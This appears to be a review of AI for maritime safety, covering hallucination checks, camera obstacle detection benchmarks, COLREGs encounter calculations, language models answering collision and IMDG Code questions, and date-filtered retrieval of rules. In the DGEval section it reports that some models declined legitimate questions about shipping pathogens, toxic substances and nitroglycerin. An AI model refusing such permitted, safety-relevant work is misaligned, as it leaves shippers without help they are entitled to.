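In 2024, Walker and colleagues proposed SafeLLM, a framework that automatically checks a language model's answers. They fine-tuned a Llama model on maintenance records from the energy company EDF to interpret turbine alarms and recommend repairs. One filter converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measures how close it is to a set of known unsafe ideas. Another checks for hallucinations by comparing the answer with other sentences the model generates at random.

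The comparison assumes that a model without a firm basis for its answer will tend to give a different one each time. Suppose it gives a particular wrong torque for a bolt with probability $p$. Five independent samples will all give that value with probability $p^5$. If $p$ is 0.2, the chance is 0.03%, and disagreement among the samples will almost certainly reveal the problem. If $p$ is 0.95, the chance is 77%, and the wrong torque will usually pass.

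A model can easily be that consistent and still be wrong. If the maintenance records contain a torque that the manufacturer has since changed, every sample may repeat the old value. If crews often reset an alarm without finding its cause, a model trained on their records may recommend a reset every time. Retrieval can cause the same problem, because all the samples may rely on one passage about the wrong engine. As with an ensemble, agreement among samples that share the same training and sources is only weak evidence that they are right. The unsafe-idea filter may not help, since changing the torque value barely changes the meaning of a sentence.

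Disagreement between answers is a good reason to stop and consult the manual. But a checker will raise false alarms if it treats correct answers as conflicting when they differ only in wording.

### Trials with confirmed faults

To find out whether a fault detector works on machines and in seasons it was not trained on, operators would need several years of records from many machines, with each fault confirmed by inspection. Developers would train the detector on some machines and seasons, fix the alarm threshold, and test it on the others. They should report false alarms per machine-year, the share of faults detected and the warning time for each machine. Inspectors would also have to examine some machines for which the detector had raised no alarm, because missed faults would otherwise go uncounted.

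Measuring a fault detector's reliability takes many machines, but not an unattainable number. At one fault per 1,000 machine-days, a farm of 64 turbines would have about 23 faults a year. If a detector caught 22 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 78%, so several farms would have to take part. Velasco-Gallego and Chybowski describe a method by Kalafatelis and colleagues for training a shared maintenance model across ships without pooling their raw data. This could ease companies' reluctance to share, though someone would still have to confirm the faults. For failures as rare as a broken mooring line, even a whole fleet may supply too few cases.

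Maintenance assistants could be tested fairly sooner, because the test needs only past faults for which engineers have established the cause and remedy. Crews would diagnose some faults with the assistant and others with the manuals alone, and assessors would record the time taken and the number of harmful recommendations. The cases should include outdated values, manuals for the wrong engine and questions that no document answers. Running the repeated-sample check on the same cases would show how many wrong answers the check fails to flag.

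## Camera detection and collision avoidance

An unmanned boat steers with a chain of programs. Sensors supply images and distances, a detector finds objects in them, and a tracker follows each object over time. Other programs then estimate the risk of collision and choose a manoeuvre. The detector is nearly always a learned model, while the later steps are often ordinary code. Each program largely relies on the previous one's output being correct.

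### How an early error spreads

Every sensor works badly in some conditions. A camera loses contrast in fog and darkness, glare can wipe out part of its image, and spray on the lens blurs the picture. Radar works in fog, but echoes from the waves can hide the echo of a small plastic boat. Larger ships also broadcast their position over a radio system called AIS, but many small craft don't carry it. The broadcast position comes from satellite navigation, which an attacker can jam or falsify. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) lists jamming and false signals among the foreseeable failures of autonomous vessels.

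The detector may miss a boat or mistake a reflection for one. It can also detect a real object but misjudge its position. Suppose a buoy is 1,000 metres from a camera mounted 3 metres above the water. The buoy's waterline is then only about 0.17 degrees below the horizontal. If the boat pitches and the program misjudges the camera's angle by 0.1 degrees, it will calculate a distance of about 630 or 2,400 metres, depending on the direction of the error.

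Programs can reduce this error by finding the horizon in the image. *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which programs had to find buoys in an image and match them to a chart. The winning program first estimated the horizon to correct for the boat's roll. About 92% of its detections were right, but it found only 69% of the buoys.

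The tracker links detections over time to estimate each object's course and speed. It may lose a boat behind a wave. It may also swap the identities of two boats that pass close together, and its estimates then combine the movements of both. *MVTD* (2025) tested 14 trackers on 182 maritime videos, and they did worse than on other tracking benchmarks. Difficulties include reflections and low contrast between boats and water.

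### Small objects and darkness

Another of the workshop's contests used LaRS, a collection of images from the viewpoint of a small boat. Programs had to label 1,203 test images, marking water, sky, fixed obstacles and eight kinds of moving obstacle, such as boats, buoys and swimmers. The score for each kind was

$$PQ=\frac{\text{sum of overlaps for correct detections}}{TP+\tfrac12 FP+\tfrac12 FN},$$

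where $TP$ counts correct detections, $FP$ false ones and $FN$ missed objects. The overlap is 1 if the program's outline of an object is perfect. For example, a program that finds seven of ten boats with an average overlap of 0.8, and reports two that don't exist, scores $5.6/9.5$, or 59%.

The winning program scored 95.8% on water, sky and fixed obstacles but only 37.7% on moving obstacles. PanSR, a specialised maritime model that the organisers ran for comparison, reached 43.0% on moving obstacles. All eight kinds of moving obstacle count equally and poor outlines also lower the score, so these results don't mean that the programs missed most boats. But detection rates were lowest for the smallest objects, which were also the most numerous. A small object in the image may be a distant ship, which there is still time to detect later, but it may also be a nearby swimmer who has to be detected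 at once.

A related contest required programs to process at least 30 images a second on a small onboard computer. The winner found about 70% of the moving obstacles, and 37% of its detections were false. Yet its score for labelling pixels correctly was 94%, because large areas of water, sky and shore are easy to label. A buyer who saw only the pixel score would greatly overestimate the program's value as a lookout.

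Thermal cameras can help at night, but the best results in the thermal contest came from programs too slow to use for steering. The winner combined six models and took two to three minutes per image on a powerful processor. A boat at 15 knots travels at least half a nautical mile in that time. The organisers' simple baseline processed about 32 images a second, but its average precision was 0.31, compared with 0.49 for the winner. The winner had also trained on the test images, using its own predictions as labels, which a boat entering new waters couldn't do in advance.

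The largest drop occurred in a contest that supplied colour images, thermal images and laser distance measurements together. The table shows the overlap between predicted and true areas for moving obstacles.

| Program | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | 78.8% | 35.4% |
| Second place | 70.3% | 7.4% |
| Third place | 60.7% | 13.5% |
| Organisers' model | 70.1% | 37.0% |

Adding sensors was not enough to overcome darkness, because a program also has to learn which sensor to rely on when another fails. The winner's training explicitly included poor visibility. The LaRS results are somewhat encouraging, since the top two entries beat PanSR at night and in heavy reflections. Kiefer and colleagues attribute this to pre-training on very large general image collections.

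### Unfamiliar waters, craft and hazards

Most developers can train their models only on waters where someone has collected images. *Maritime vision datasets for autonomous navigation* (Jungbauer, Huang and Mayer, 2025) compares 25 public datasets, ten of which each came from a single area, such as one lake or the surroundings of one city.

*Frame-to-Panorama Localization and Context-Aware Sampling for Scene-Specific Ship Detection* (2026) describes a detector trained and tested on images of the same marina. It found about 90% of the vessels, and about 95% of its detections were right, but these scores may not hold elsewhere. The developers kept images from the same sequence together when they divided the data into training and test sets, which avoids one common way of inflating a score. The detector still sometimes missed larger vessels of types absent from its training data, and vessels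 in extreme sun glare. The developers expect more examples to correct this. That seems reasonable for glare, but it is harder to collect examples of vessel types that nobody anticipated.

More data from one place may not be enough either. For *WUTDet*, Liang, Bao and colleagues (2026) collected 100,576 images from the waters around Zhoushan in China, and about a third of the labelled ships are small. They report that detectors trained on this collection also did better than others on a test set drawn from several sources. However, they removed images that were severely blurred or had no ships. Their test therefore omits some of the worst images from a wet lens, and the long stretches of empty sea where false alarms would frustrate an operator.

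Some developers try to detect anything unusual instead of listing every object in advance. In *MarUCOD*, Yoon, Lee and colleagues (2025) first accept anything that looks remotely like an object, then discard what lies on land and sort the rest into known and unknown. They report a high detection rate with few false alarms, but on open water this approach still has to distinguish unfamiliar craft from unusual waves.

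The system must also interpret the unfamiliar things it detects. Christensen and colleagues tested this with vision-language models, language models that also accept images. They used 40 harbour scenes, ten each of a fire, a person overboard, a flag that warns of divers and an improvised warning sign. The models described the hazard and chose one of several short paths that another program had checked for clear water. At least 11 people judged which paths were acceptable in each scene.

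Another language model graded the descriptions of the hazard, its implications and a sensible response, and the best models scored about 0.87 out of 1. Choosing a path was harder. The best model, a version of GPT-5, chose an acceptable path in 27 of the 40 scenes. Always taking the rightmost path would have been acceptable in 20 scenes, and always holding position in 18. With so few scenes, the model's advantage over these simple rules is uncertain.

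The models recognised fires well but often missed diver flags and people in the water, sometimes mistaking them for buoys. They might still advise the boat to slow down and keep clear, but that doesn't tell an operator where the diver is. Each choice took about 16 seconds. In five runs on a real boat, Christensen and colleagues used a model that took about 30 seconds, and a person raised the initial alarm by hand. The runs showed that the parts worked together, but not that the system would have detected the hazard without help. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well be faster and more accurate.

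### A crossing encounter in numbers

The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs) define three types of encounter between power-driven vessels: head-on, crossing and overtaking. In a crossing, the vessel with the other on its right-hand side must give way. The other vessel, called the stand-on vessel, must keep its course and speed.

Navigators measure the risk by the distance at the closest point of approach and the time until the vessels reach it. *Adaptive Training for Nautical Rules of the Road* (2026) describes a training system in which students report both numbers to an imaginary captain. If $\mathbf r$ is the other vessel's position relative to one's own and $\mathbf v$ is its relative velocity, then

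$$t=-\frac{\mathbf r\cdot\mathbf v}{|\mathbf v|^2},\qquad d=|\mathbf r+\mathbf v t|.$$

Suppose an unmanned boat is heading north at 12 knots. A ship 3 nautical miles to the east and 4 to the north is heading west at 10 knots. Then $\mathbf r=(3,4)$, $\mathbf v=(-10,-12)$, and

$$t=\frac{30+48}{100+144}=0.32\text{ hours},\qquad d\approx0.26\text{ nautical miles}.$$

The vessels will pass about 470 metres apart in 19 minutes. The ship is ahead and to the right, so the boat must give way. It can turn right to pass behind the ship, but the result depends on when it turns.

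| Boat's action | Closest distance |
|---|---|
| Keeps course and speed | 0.26 nautical miles |
| Turns right by 30 degrees at once | 1.7 nautical miles |
| Makes the same turn 12 minutes later | 0.8 nautical miles |

In the last case the boat turns while the ship is still almost 2 nautical miles away, but late detection has already reduced the passing distance by more than half.

A tracking error can be worse than a delay because it may prevent the turn. If the tracker estimates the ship's course 10 degrees too far to the north, the calculated passing distance rises from 0.26 to 0.6 nautical miles. A false AIS position half a mile too far north has nearly the same effect. If the boat gives way only when the calculated distance is below half a mile, either error will keep it from turning. Radar could reveal the false position because it measures the ship's distance directly, but only if a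 program compares radar with AIS.

To choose a manoeuvre, many systems simulate a set of possible courses and speeds. Christensen and colleagues describe a common method that scores each option on collision risk, rule violations and the effort of manoeuvring. This is ordinary optimisation, and engineers can inspect the scoring, but every simulation starts from the tracker's estimates. If the tracker estimates a ship's course wrongly, the program may give a poor turn a good score and choose it.

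### Rules that need judgement

The geometry in the example is easy to program, but the boundaries between types of encounter are not always clear. The regulations define an encounter as head-on when the vessels meet on "nearly reciprocal" courses, but give no angle. *Staying on Spec* (2026) counts an approach within 10 degrees of straight ahead as head-on and an approach from the right as a crossing. In a head-on encounter both vessels must turn right, whereas in a crossing one of them must hold its course. Near the boundary, an error of a few degrees can therefore change the program's prediction of what the other vessel will do.

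Timing needs similar choices. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) writes the rules as formal logic. If an encounter persists for a set time, the give-way vessel must turn within a second time limit and remove the risk of collision within twice that limit. A computer can check such a rule exactly, but someone still has to choose the limits. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) notes that terms such as "safe distance" have no standard numerical definition.

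"Safe speed" shows why a single number would not work. The regulations require a speed at which the vessel can avoid a collision and stop in a suitable distance, given the visibility, traffic and its own handling. For an unmanned boat, visibility should arguably mean the range at which its detector works reliably. If the detector finds a kayak only at 300 metres, a boat at 20 knots has 29 seconds to respond, however far a human lookout could see. The regulations already require vessels with radar to allow for small craft that the radar may not detect at an adequate range, and the same caution makes sense for cameras.

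The vessels' positions and courses also don't always determine which one gives way. A power-driven vessel must normally keep clear of a vessel that is fishing or under sail, even one approaching from its left. Liang and colleagues labelled every vessel in their collection as "ship", partly because they consider detailed types unimportant for avoiding collisions. That goes too far, because a detector with only one label can't distinguish a trawler with its nets out from any other vessel. Another source has to identify the trawler.

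When vessels can't see each other in fog, neither has the right to stand on (keep its course and speed), and one that detects another by radar alone must judge the risk of collision and take early action. A program that applies the ordinary crossing rule in fog may keep a vessel on course when it should be getting out of the way.

Some vessels also break the COLREGs. The same review of decision support cites an analysis of 513 reported collisions, which found that such violations were the largest contributing factor. In simulations for *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025), about 3–4% of 2,000 traffic scenarios ended in a collision, and these occurred when the other vessel did not respond according to the rules. For such cases, the regulations require the stand-on vessel to act when the give-way vessel's action alone can't prevent a collision. *Auditable and Deployable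 Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) adds that the encounter rules cover only pairs of vessels. With three vessels, one might have to hold its course for the second and turn for the third, so its program needs a way to decide which duty comes first.

### Language models and the COLREGs

Because of these difficulties, researchers turned to language models, which can at least take in facts that nobody wrote into a formula. Researchers on a Swedish project, COLREG 2, had concluded that the collision-avoidance algorithms they examined had severe limitations, and they doubted that suitable ones would appear soon. *COLREG 3* (Sanchez Heres, Weber and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary study at Chalmers University of Technology and partner institutions, then explored whether models such as GPT-4 could help navigators resolve complex traffic situations by supporting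 their decisions, with a person still in charge.

A year later, Llamarine's developers claimed considerably more, reporting a total score of 24.8 on their own benchmark, compared with 21.9 for GPT-4o and 22.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The benchmark included 665 questions asked by users of an online forum, which made it more realistic. But GPT-4o both helped to write Llamarine's training answers and marked the test, so the marking may have favoured a familiar style.

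Nguyen and colleagues published one crossing encounter in full. In it, a user sees a vessel on the left on radar, with speed over ground in use, and asks what to do. All three models answered that the user's vessel should stand on, watch the other closely and be ready to act. Llamarine also treated a closest approach below 0.5 nautical miles as a close encounter and suggested emergency action if it fell below 0.2 nautical miles with no response from the other vessel. Nguyen and colleagues present such thresholds as a strength, and they do make the answer easier to use, but the regulations contain no such numbers, and a large tanker may need to act much sooner.

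More seriously, none of the three answers asked whether the vessels could see each other. The user had mentioned only radar, and the advice to stand on would be wrong in fog. The answers also failed to mention that navigators generally use speed through the water to judge an encounter, because a strong current can make a ship's track over the ground differ from its heading. Claude's answer described the use of speed over ground as good. An expert marker would probably have noticed both omissions.

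*Navigation-GPT* (2025) supplies a language model with the calculated distance and time of closest approach, so the model doesn't have to work them out itself. In a simulated crossing with a ship on the right, the system correctly identified its own ship as the give-way vessel and turned right. It also handled a three-ship encounter. The paper describes the system's decisions in complex encounters as comparable to human performance, but a few prepared encounters are too little evidence for that claim, especially when the system receives accurate positions.

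*WaterVideoQA* (2026) includes perception in its test by using questions about video from a vessel, such as whether it is in a safe channel or what to do about a boat directly ahead. Answering from video is closer to a lookout's work than answering from a written description. Good answers would still not be enough to justify letting a model steer, because the models in Christensen and colleagues' test were much better at describing hazards than at choosing a path.

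### Accidents in US Navy trials

Reuters reported in August 2025 on two accidents in US Navy trials of unmanned boats. In a test off California, one boat stalled, and while staff tried to fix a software fault, another ran into its side and over its deck. Some weeks earlier, an unmanned boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. A person with knowledge of the matter told Reuters that the accidents resulted from both software failures and human error, including failed communication between the boats' own systems and separate autonomy software.

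The second accident seems to have been a failure of control and procedure, since neither a human lookout nor a machine-learning detector could have prevented it by seeing better. The first is harder to classify. The moving boat may have failed to detect the stalled one, or it may have detected it but not received or carried out a command to turn. The reported causes suggest ordinary software and human error, but they don't rule out a contribution from a machine-learning detector. Investigators can tell which happened only if the boat records each program's inputs and outputs.

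### Testing the whole chain

Establishing safety from accident-free hours at sea takes a long time. If boats have no collisions in $n$ hours, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about $3/n$ per hour. Showing a rate below one collision per 100,000 hours would therefore take about 300,000 hours without a collision, or 34 years of continuous operation by a single boat. Most of those hours would be in easy conditions, and after any major software update it would be unclear whether the earlier hours still counted as evidence.

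Staged encounters would give an answer sooner. Testers could send remotely controlled targets across a boat's path by day and night, in glare, spray and fog, in waters absent from its training data. The targets should include kayaks, unusual craft and vessels that break navigation rules. For each condition, testers would report the range of first reliable detection, the error in estimated course, the closest distance to the target and the number of needless turns. They should also run the same encounters in simulation, giving the system the targets' exact positions. If it then avoided collisions that it had failed to avoid at sea, the fault would lie in perception. If it still collided, the fault would lie in its assessment of the situation or choice of manoeuvre. Trained watch officers facing the same encounters would provide a standard for comparison.

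Testers could give language models pairs of encounters that differ in one decisive fact, such as whether the weather is clear or foggy, whether the other vessel is on the left or the right, or whether it is a cargo ship or a trawler that is fishing. Experienced navigators would grade each action without knowing which model chose it. A model that understands the rules should change its action when the new fact requires it, but not when only the wording changes.

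## Language models answering questions about maritime rules

The collision regulations are short, widely reproduced and rarely amended, so most language models have probably been trained on many copies of the full text. The IMDG Code is longer, costs money and changes every two years. Someone who asks a model where to stow a drum needs the rule in force when the ship sails, with every exception for the substance in the drum. Without access to the Code, even the best model in the main published test is often wrong about stowage codes and usually wrong about which section contains a rule. Access to the official text should help a great deal, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much it helps with maritime rules.

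### Why a model invents a clause number

A language model writes one small piece of text at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and developers train it to make the text in its training data as probable as possible. In symbols, they minimise

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}),$$

where $w_t$ is the piece of text at position $t$ and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. If the stowage category of a substance appears often enough in the training data, the model can learn it. If it never appears, the model can still learn which categories are common among similar substances.

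Suppose 70% of the flammable liquids in the training data are in stowage category B. A model that has learned this pattern will give B a probability of about 70% for a liquid that was not in that data, and will usually answer B. That answer will be wrong for 30% of such liquids, and it will read the same whether the model has learned the actual entry or only the pattern. A model can produce a false section number even more easily, because section numbers follow a regular format. The number can look right but belong to another topic or to no section.

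Gaps of this kind are likely because IMO sells the full Code in print and electronic editions. Thomas and colleagues therefore think that ordinary web text is unlikely to contain it systematically. Models would have learned instead from guidance notes, circulars, company procedures and training materials that paraphrase parts of it. Chemistry and safety literature often mentions a substance's main hazard class but is unlikely to list its stowage code. This explanation fits the test scores well, but outsiders can't confirm it because developers don't disclose their training data.

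### What the models got right and wrong

DGEval, published in August 2026, has 1,678 questions based on Amendment 42-24 of the Code. They fall into four groups:

- 520 multiple-choice questions from NCB Hazcheck's online courses. Most have four options and one right answer, so guessing would score about 25%.
- 360 of the same questions without the options. The model writes its own answer and another language model marks it.
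- 485 lookups in the Dangerous Goods List, such as the official shipping name for a UN number or the stowage code for a substance.
- 313 questions for which the model has to name the chapter and section of the Code that contain the answer.

Thomas and colleagues tested 13 models in April and May 2026, without web search or any text from the Code. They ran many of the models at several settings for how long the model reasons before it answers, for a total of 35 configurations. The table shows selected models at the setting that did best on multiple choice.

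| Model | Multiple choice | Written answers | Table lookup | Naming the section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 95.8% | 86.0% | 89.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 90.7% | 79.2% | 82.7% | 30.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 72.1% | 78.8% | 83.7% | 20.2% |
| Gemma 4, 31B (Google) | 66.2% | 44.1% | 23.3% | 5.2% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B (Meta) | 36.3% | 39.2% | 23.0% | 6.6% |
| Llamarine | 35.7% | 40.7% | 20.0% | 3.4% |
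| Average of all 35 configurations | 65.7% | 59.1% | 54.9% | 14.2% |

Llamarine did no better overall than the general Llama model, and both were only about ten points above guessing on multiple choice.

Practitioners type open questions, so the scores for written answers are closer to real use than the multiple-choice scores. Without the answer options, Gemini's score fell by about ten points and Gemma's by 22, which suggests that Gemma could often select a right answer but not produce one.

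The marks for written answers are less certain than the others. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which comes from the same company as the winning model, marked them. Two of NCB Hazcheck's experts reviewed a sample of its ratings and broadly agreed with 74% and 71% of them. The team considers this good alignment, but it leaves more than a quarter of the sampled ratings in doubt. Those ratings also covered qualities such as clarity, so the review is only an indirect check on the marks for correctness. Bias in the marking probably does not explain the winning Gemini model's lead, because it also led on multiple choice and lookup, which no language model marked.

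The scores for naming a section are by far the lowest. This is a practical problem because users need the right section number to check an answer. Longer reasoning did little to help with this. At its longest reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 57.9% to 75.5% on multiple choice but fell from 10.6% to 7.5% on naming the section. Reasoning can help a model pick the most plausible of four options, but the model can't deduce an arbitrary section number that it never learned.

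### How the team estimated human performance

Thomas and colleagues give 83.8% as the human score on the multiple-choice questions. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored higher. The human score is an estimate because the course platform does not record scores below the 75% pass mark. The platform also lets candidates retake an assessment as often as they like.

The average of all recorded attempts was 88.4%. When the team kept only each candidate's earliest recorded attempt at each part of a course, the average fell to 87.7%. Some of those attempts may still have followed failures that the platform did not record.

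The team then estimated the missing scores. About 11.1% of passing candidates had exactly 100%, and the team treated them as a separate group. To the other passing scores it fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, and extended the curve below the pass mark. The fitted curve has a mean of $8.91/(8.91+1.93)$, or 82.2%, and the calculation places 21.4% of all candidates below 75%. Candidates with perfect scores then make up 11.1% of the remaining 78.6%, or 8.7% of everyone, and the overall average is

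$$0.087\times100\%+0.913\times82.2\%\approx83.8\%.$$

The part of the curve below 75% is not based on any recorded scores. The correction implies that failing attempts averaged about 69%. If the same number of candidates had failed with an average of 50%, the human score would be about 80%. The team describes 83.8% as approximate and treats it as an upper bound, since candidates take the test straight after studying the material.

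Gemini therefore seems to remember more of the course than a typical candidate does, but it would not necessarily make fewer mistakes at work. The candidates range from newcomers to experienced practitioners in unknown proportions, and they answered from memory. A practitioner with a real consignment would open the Code or use compliance software, and should be right much more often.

### Stowage and segregation

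The models' mistakes were concentrated in a few topics. On multiple-choice questions, the average score across all configurations was 82–85% for the easiest topics (documents and two parts of classification) but only about 50% for stowage and for segregation on board ship.

The lookups showed the same pattern. Models averaged 74.3% on the main hazard class but 39.8% on stowage codes, 25.5% on segregation codes and 18.4% on segregation groups. A stowage code is a short label such as SW2, which means the goods must be kept clear of living quarters. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored perfectly on the easiest columns of the list but 51.5% on stowage codes.

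This weakness barely shows in its overall lookup score of 89.6%. UN numbers and shipping names account for half of that score. The four columns for stowage categories, stowage codes, segregation codes and segregation groups together account for about 9%, so a model could get all of them wrong and still score about 91%. The company's experts rated these columns only 1 or 2 out of 10 for importance, which is odd because they rated the main course topics on stowage and segregation at 9 or 10.

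The 51.5% is also rough. Thomas and colleagues sampled the lookups by importance weight, so probably only about a dozen of the 485 asked for a stowage code. The separate multiple-choice questions show the same weakness, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Segregation is difficult partly because one answer depends on several facts. Suppose an answer requires five facts, and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. It will have all five right only

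$$0.95^5\approx77\%$$

of the time. A single wrong fact can be enough to put two incompatible substances side by side.

The people who load and operate ships depend most on these topics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its longest reasoning setting scored 82.3% on the questions for packers and cargo handlers but 70.8% on those for ship loaders, which is below the pass mark. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a much smaller gap, scoring 98.8% and 94.8%.

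### How much weight the scores can bear

Each configuration answered each question only once. Many models can give a different answer on a second attempt, so a difference of a point or two between settings is weak evidence that one is better. The large differences between topics are more reliable.

A few of the answers counted as wrong were refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 declined four questions, on subjects that included pathogens and inhalation toxicity, and GPT-5.5 declined one about nitroglycerin. Companies ship such substances legally, and a refusal does not help someone who has to pack them safely.

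NCB Hazcheck has a commercial interest in the result. Besides training, it sells software that checks dangerous-goods shipments, the kind of compliance system that Thomas and colleagues recommend for verifying a model's answers. It also keeps the questions and answers private. This is sensible, because developers could otherwise train their models on the test, but outsiders can't check the answer key for mistakes. The company's own experts checked 22 of the lookup questions. The company plans a service that will score answers from other developers without revealing the key.

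The scores do not cover models released after May 2026, which may well do better. Other tests are a poor substitute. EvalScope's *MaritimeBench*, for example, has multiple-choice questions in Chinese about navigation, marine engineering and seafaring, but a model can answer such questions correctly and still get the current text of a rule wrong.

### Two editions in force at once

The right answer to a question about the IMDG Code can depend on the year. Each amendment is optional in its first year and mandatory in its second, and in its third year shippers may use either it or its successor. If IMO keeps to this cycle, the sequence will be:

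| Year | Amendment 41-22 | Amendment 42-24 | Amendment 43-26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Valid | Valid | Not yet valid |
| 2026 | Expired | Mandatory | Not yet valid |
| 2027 | Expired | Valid | Valid |
| 2028 | Expired | Expired | Mandatory |

In 2027, a model could therefore give two different but correct answers about the same container. A useful answer has to name the edition it is based on. If a shipper takes a packing rule from one edition and a marking rule from the other, the shipment may comply with neither.

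The newest classification rules are not always the ones in force. DNV's *Now available* (2026) announces a July 2026 edition of its rules, with 92 documents, that takes effect on 1 January 2027. A model that gave a designer the newest text in October 2026 would be giving requirements that did not apply yet. Old text can also matter for years because, as DNV explains, the requirements for a ship depend partly on its age.

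DGEval barely measures whether a model's answers reflect the current edition of the Code. Thomas and colleagues estimate that Amendment 42-24 changed less than 0.5% of the Code's content. If the questions covered the Code evenly, the changes would affect about eight of the 1,678. The number may be smaller, because the company keeps most questions about specific amendments in a separate refresher course. A model that answered every question correctly according to the previous edition would lose less than half a percentage point.

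For the same reason, most users would not be harmed by an answer based on the previous edition. The risk falls mainly on people whose goods the amendment affects, such as shippers of sodium-ion batteries. The overall score does not show how often a model gives them the old rule.

### Measuring outdated knowledge

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tests how language models handle changes in German statutes. A language model wrote 697 questions whose answers depend on a change in the law, and legal experts accepted 312 of them. One question concerns a tenant who objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. The objection is valid under the law in force from January 2025, but before then the tenant needed a signed letter.

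For 115 of the questions, the law changed after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Without access to documents, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion on 40% of these and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 24%. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would score about 50%. Scores this low suggest the models were confidently applying the old law. ChatGPT-5.1 never declined to answer, while Claude declined 22 times.

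These are worst-case results, because Prior and colleagues deliberately chose questions for which the old law gives the wrong answer. They also told the models to rely only on the legal texts provided but provided none in this part of the experiment, which may have lowered the scores somewhat. The models date from 2025, and statutes differ from cargo rules. Still, the experiment supports the expectation that a model with an old cutoff will be wrong about few IMDG Code rules in total, but about most of those that have changed.

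A model with a later cutoff can make the opposite mistake and apply a newer law to a case governed by the older one. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tests whether models can choose the right version of a law, using questions based on court judgments. Models scored over 70% when the newer law governed the case and below 25% when the older one did. They did well when asked about the law directly, so the difficulty was in applying it to a case. A reminder about dates improved their accuracy.

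The evidence for a general preference for new law is mixed, though. Prior and colleagues compared questions about older and more recent events and found a clear advantage for recent ones only when the models searched the web. In shipping, a preference for new law would matter in 2027, when some shippers will still use Amendment 42-24, and in later disputes over how a container was packed years earlier.

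### Web search and official text

The obvious remedy is to let the model look up the rule. Thomas and colleagues tested this by giving web search to three smaller commercial models, run at their lowest reasoning settings, on two of the four groups of questions.

| Model | Lookup, no search | Lookup, with search | Multiple choice, no search | Multiple choice, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 69.3% | 57.9% | 51.0% |
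| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.9% | 87.8% | 65.9% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 32.2% | 81.9% | 53.6% | 53.2% |

Search raised the average lookup score by 25 points and left the multiple-choice average almost unchanged, but its effect varied widely between models. On lookup, GPT-5.4 Mini gained almost 50 points, while Claude gained fewer than six, at 538 times the cost per question. On multiple choice, Claude lost almost seven points.

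One explanation is that a lookup needs a single value, which a web page may contain, whereas many multiple-choice questions require the model to combine several provisions. Another is that web pages rarely contain those provisions in full. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody gave the models the Code itself.

It is also unclear whether search helped with the dangerous questions. UN numbers and shipping names make up half the lookup score and appear on many safety data sheets, so they could account for a large part of the 25-point gain. The team did not report how search changed the scores for stowage codes, and did not test search with the largest models or on written answers.

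The best way to look up single values may be an ordinary database rather than a language model. Once a user knows the UN number and shipping name, the database can return the stowage code exactly as someone entered it. Language models are more useful for finding and explaining provisions in running text, where retrieval from official documents can help.

Prior and colleagues tested that kind of retrieval on German law. Their system works in four steps:

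1. It extracts the date of the events from the question.
2. It removes every version of a provision that was not in force on that date.
3. The model identifies the statute, and the system searches the remaining text, either by similarity of meaning or through the table of contents.
4. The model receives the full text of the provisions found and writes an answer.

The table shows how often each model reached the fully correct conclusion. The last column gives the range for the two ways of searching.

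| Model and questions | No documents | Web search | Retrieval filtered by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1, law changed after cutoff | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, law changed after cutoff | 24% | 63% | 83–87% |
| ChatGPT-5.2, older law applies | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older law applies | 35% | 64% | 79–81% |
| DeepSeek v3.2, older law applies | 37% | 40% | 44–50% |

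Retrieval filtered by date was better than web search for every model, though only slightly for DeepSeek. The filter seems to matter a lot, since accuracy dropped substantially when the team removed it for a subset of questions.

The reason lies in how similarity search works. Software converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers, $q$ and $d$, that represent their meaning, and ranks the passages by

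$$\text{similarity}=\frac{q\cdot d}{|q|\,|d|}.$$

If two editions of a paragraph differ only in a single limit or the word "not", their lists and scores will be nearly identical. *VersionRAG* (2025) gives an example from software manuals. A question about version 15.14.0 of a program also retrieved passages about versions 14.21.3 and 16.20.2, and the model answered wrongly although it had the right passage. Storing each passage's date and edition separately and filtering by them avoids this mistake.

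Even good retrieval can miss relevant passages. El Kassimi, Fourati and Alouini (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Reliable Interpretation of Radio Regulations*, report that their search found the right material about 97% of the time, by a measure they designed. That may be enough for a question that depends on one passage. But if a segregation question needs five passages, and the search has an independent 97% chance of finding each, it will find all five only about 86% of the time.

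### The classification societies' assistants

ClassNK launched a retrieval assistant called Survey Compass in August 2026. According to MarineLink's *ClassNK Launches Survey Compass AI Assistant for Ship Management* (2026), shipowners and managers can ask it about classification surveys and receive a summary with links to the sources. The assistant is still in beta. Its first version covers Part B of ClassNK's rules for steel ships, its guidance for undergoing surveys, and its technical information. ClassNK plans to add international conventions, flag state requirements, and data about individual ships.

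ClassNK argues that basing answers on source documents reduces the risk of inaccuracies and that users can verify each answer through the links. That is reasonable, but ClassNK does not say how large the remaining risk is. Hansa reports that the user remains responsible for the final technical assessment.

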